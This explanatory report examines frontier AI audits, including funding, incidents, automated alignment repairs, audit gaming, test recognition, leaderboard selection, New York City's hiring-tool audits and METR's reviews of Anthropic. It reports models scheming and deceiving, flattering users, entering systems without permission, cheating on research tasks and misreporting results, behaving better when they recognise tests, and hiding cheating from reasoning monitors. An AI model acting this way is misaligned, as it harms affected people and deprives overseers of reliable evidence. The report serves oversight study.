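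Developers still do most of the testing of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Developers carried out 68% of the evaluations. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

Test results can affect a release. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release and safeguards to risk thresholds, and that evaluations help determine whether a model has reached one. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out from its tests that the model would help someone make biological weapons. The outside evaluator Apollo Research had tested an early version, found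 that it schemed and deceived people, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic was still training the model at that point, so it may never have intended to release that version. It later released one that it considered much improved.

A month earlier, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had thought the model's manner was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company later promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

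### Incidents that testing caused and scans missed

Automated review lets a developer search far more records than its staff could read, but someone still has to choose which records to search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. It found them using an AI agent that searched about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

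Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person would have needed nearly 400 working years to read them at five minutes each. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The prospect of METR's review led Anthropic to look at the records again, though METR had not discovered the missing incident itself.

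Tests can also do harm. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and that the test ran without the safeguards used in generally released models. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. If cheaper audits mean many more runs, auditors will need secure test environments.

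These and similar incidents seem to have had larger effects than most routine audits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives scores, and delaying it can cost a developer far more than an audit.

### An AI researcher that repaired ten faults

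Finding a fault is only useful if someone can repair it, and in 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude could do the repairs. Claude worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each one, it searched the research literature, proposed a training method, trained a model with it, tested the result and tried again. Anthropic barred it from training the model to imitate Claude and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

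Anthropic measured each repair by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. If a model scores 60 out of 100, closing 85% of the gap raises its score to 94. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception it averaged 85%, while methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, averaged 20%. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run, so the comparison favours Claude. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller difference than between the averages.

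The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen while developing them, including Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap using just over 2,000 training examples. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

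Cheap repairs would strengthen the case for cheap audits. In the earlier cost example, a lower audit fee saved only about 5%, because the repair still cost 1,000. If automation also cut the repair cost to 100, the total would fall from 1,046 to 146. A developer would then have much less reason to avoid learning about a fault.

But these were faults that existing tests could measure. Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or new to have a test, and that it did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Claude also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts. Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could cheat by extracting test answers from a remote server or reporting only its best results. Another Claude model monitored for cheating. Anthropic believes it caught most attempts, because the cheating usually showed in the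 written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

### Training a model to pass the audit

Training a model on an audit's own questions may teach it to pass the audit without removing the fault. Suppose a model deceives users in 30 out of 100 kinds of situation, and an audit covers 20 of the 100, including 6 where the model deceives. The developer trains the model until it no longer deceives in those 6. The model will now get a perfect audit result whether it has learned to be honest in general or only in the 20 situations covered, but in the second case it will still deceive users in the other 24.

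Withheld tests can distinguish the two models. In this example, if ten situations were chosen at random from the 80 that the audit did not cover, there would be a 98% chance that the second model still deceives users in at least one of them. But once the developer also trains on those ten, they no longer provide independent evidence. Frequent, cheap testing can therefore use up a set of withheld questions quickly. An auditing agent can write new questions, provided they differ enough from the old ones.

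The developer also must not see the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a method that prevents Google from seeing an evaluator's test prompts. It also describes a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group, that keeps prompts in reserve to rotate them. The secure computation for a confidential biosecurity benchmark took just over a minute, so hiding the questions takes fairly little time.

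Training can also remove the evidence that auditors rely on. The monitor in the repair study read Claude's reasoning for signs of cheating. If graders reward or punish that reasoning during training, a model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and still cheat. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure among the training faults that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. AuditBench provides a controlled example, in which training that penalised confessions made models stop admitting to their planted behaviours without removing those behaviours.

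Outsiders have trouble judging how often this happens in released models. Cotra argues that although companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. A developer could reduce this doubt by publishing which tests it used during training and which it kept for the final check.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested can pass an audit. Suppose a model would deceive users in 10% of a certain kind of situation, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, an auditor will observe deception in only 2% of the tests. If more realistic tests reduce recognition to 42%, the observed rate rises to 5.8%, even though the model hasn't changed.

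In 2025, about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained statements by the model that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals connected with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The suspicion had therefore made its behaviour look better. Suppressing these signals requires access to the model's internal workings.

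For the second version of Petri, Anthropic tried to make the tests more realistic. Some clues that a model is being tested, such as a user who behaves implausibly, can be removed without changing what is tested. But a test of whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give it that authority, which is itself a clue. The changes made Claude models less likely to say that they recognized a test. The median reduction, relative to the original rate, was 21.7% from rewriting the scenarios, 37.2% from filtering out the auditor's unrealistic moves, and 47.3% from doing both. Even with both changes, the models still said they were being tested in many cases.

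Most models misbehaved about as often in the more realistic tests. If recognition had been hiding a lot of misbehaviour, the observed rate should have risen, as in the example above. But the measurements covered only the occasions when a model said it suspected a test, and it might have suspected others without saying so. The new scenarios also hid temptations among ordinary details, and some models missed them, so a lower rate of misbehaviour may mean only that the model never noticed the opportunity.

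In August 2026, researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that models adapt to the person they think they are talking to. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the researchers gave models the same tasks but changed the user's apparent identity. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to be from an AI laboratory. The average effect was small, but it matters for audits because laboratory staff run many of them. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer models did not, but they may still recognise users without mentioning it.

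One response is to study what models do in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of past conversations do not let auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors can use samples of real use to check whether test results carry over, and artificial tests to explore dangers that have not yet occurred.

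### Publishing the best of many scores

Developers can distort the results of a public leaderboard by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few large developers could do this on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

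Even identical versions get different scores, because each receives votes from different users on different questions. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, and their scores differed by 17 points. If chance typically moved a score by 10 points in either direction (one standard deviation), the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points above its true level on average.

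The leaderboard's operators disputed the study's calculations and argued that new votes correct an inflated score. The argument about new votes is partly right, since in the example, nine times as many new votes would reduce the 20-point advantage to 2 points. But new votes don't help if the developer releases a different model. Meta advertised the score of an experimental version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and ranked second. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard.

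The leaderboard's operators tightened their rules after the Llama 4 episode but continued to allow private tests. They told critics it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody could use. That is a reasonable answer for someone choosing a chatbot, but readers still can't tell how many attempts a developer made to get its score. In September 2025 the operators began selling evaluations to developers, which gave them a commercial reason to keep developers satisfied. The leaderboard measures user preference, not safety, but a developer could select which safety results to publish in the same way.

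### New York City's required audits

New York City's experience shows that a law requiring companies to publish audit results fails if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them. Since July 2023, employers there have had to get a yearly independent bias audit of any automated tool they use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. They must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

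The audit is cheaper and simpler than an audit of a frontier model. An auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum and doesn't require an employer to fix or stop using a biased tool.

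The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor or overrides a human decision. An employer can therefore skip the audit by saying that its managers give the score less weight.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law, because some may not have used an automated hiring tool and others may have decided that theirs was not covered. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The employers' tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results may also have chosen not to publish them.

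The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The city relied on complaints from job seekers, who rarely know whether software has rejected them, and it received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period under review.

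This is some of the best evidence on compulsory AI audits, because the researchers studied employers as a group instead of relying on companies that volunteered. It doesn't show whether hiring became fairer, since nobody compared hiring at audited employers with hiring elsewhere. Technical difficulty can't explain the low number of published audits. Cheaper auditing tools would have given the employers that skipped the audit little more reason to get one, because skipping it was free.

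### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic involve more judgement than New York's ratios. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting on aims Anthropic had not intended, for example by sabotaging safety research. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

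METR found the evidence in the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if one had existed. Some of the examples METR saw were missing from the public report, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of the public version would believe.

If a model is safe mainly because it can't do very much, a more capable successor may not be safe. Auditors also have trouble measuring how much a model can do. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread instructions and made poor research choices. To set a limit by testing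 alone, METR would need to write harder tasks, which takes expert work that a cheap auditing agent may not be able to replace.

METR had raised similar doubts in earlier reviews. In October 2025, METR (2025) worried that Claude Opus 4 could be reasoning in misaligned ways that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious. In March 2026, METR (2026) was mainly concerned that test recognition might have weakened the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes, but METR's October review shows that the evidence was still too weak.

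The clearest effect of these reviews has been changes to the documents themselves, such as the revisions METR expected to the February report. METR's review also pointed out that the report overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. A better report can help managers and regulators make better decisions, but it is only indirect evidence of a safer model.

### More access and more redactions

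For the October review, METR had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. For a smaller evaluation the month before, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

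Access has since improved. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that a six-member METR team has near-employee access, company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. With access of this kind, METR agreed in November that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research had been low for the July models, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

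Readers could check less of the evidence than before in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers catch up. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that evidence had been redacted and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Greater access probably improved METR's judgement, but outsiders have to take more of it on trust.

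In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the legal website Just Security, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Chiodo told Krywko that even a million documents are useless to auditors unless they can also talk to the people involved. He also worried that auditors who share an office and go for drinks with staff will find it harder to criticise them.

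In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners propose that evaluators control their own reports, avoid other significant business with the developer and refuse any payment that depends on the findings. They also ask each developer to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Readers could then compare METR's judgement with another organisation's even when they can't see the evidence, but few organisations have the necessary staff.

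Most auditors still see much less than METR does at Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that others have received little time or information. Developers largely decide what gets tested, who tests it and what the public sees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). An outside audit may therefore find nothing serious because the developer did not let the auditor look in the right place.

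### How often developers respond to findings

The broadest evidence on how companies respond to evaluations comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). It covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, which contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. It classified 211 of these as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company, and 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

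Companies may have responded more often than the Belfer Center counted, because it would miss a fix made quietly or in the next model, or a safeguard announced without naming the evaluator. Some findings may also have concerned old models that the developer was about to replace. But even if companies do repair most faults, their customers have no easy way to find out.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and questions whether an outside evaluation has ever blocked, delayed or restricted a model. That doubt is probably too strong if voluntary changes count. In 2025, for example, US government evaluators found two security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Engineers could confirm these vulnerabilities and check the repair, as they can with bugs found by fuzzing. The doubt is better supported for compulsory changes. The Belfer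 Center found that policymakers responded in some way to 40 of the 211 hazards, but only one of the 40 involved binding action.

Even documented repairs don't show how much an audit contributed. Suppose evaluators report 100 faults and 40 of them are gone from the next model. If 30 of 100 similar unreported faults are also gone, because newer models are better in general, the reports account for only about 10 of the 40 repairs. No study of frontier models has had such a comparison group. Researchers could build a rough one by having auditors test several companies' models for the same fault, report it to only some of the companies at first, and retest all the models a few months later. They would have to exclude dangerous faults, since it would be wrong to hide those from a developer.

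Anthropic appears in so many of these cases because it publishes a lot about its own faults and has let METR see more than most developers allow. A company that does this is probably more willing than average to act on what an auditor finds, so Anthropic's record is a poor guide to how a reluctant developer would respond to a cheap audit that a customer or a law required.
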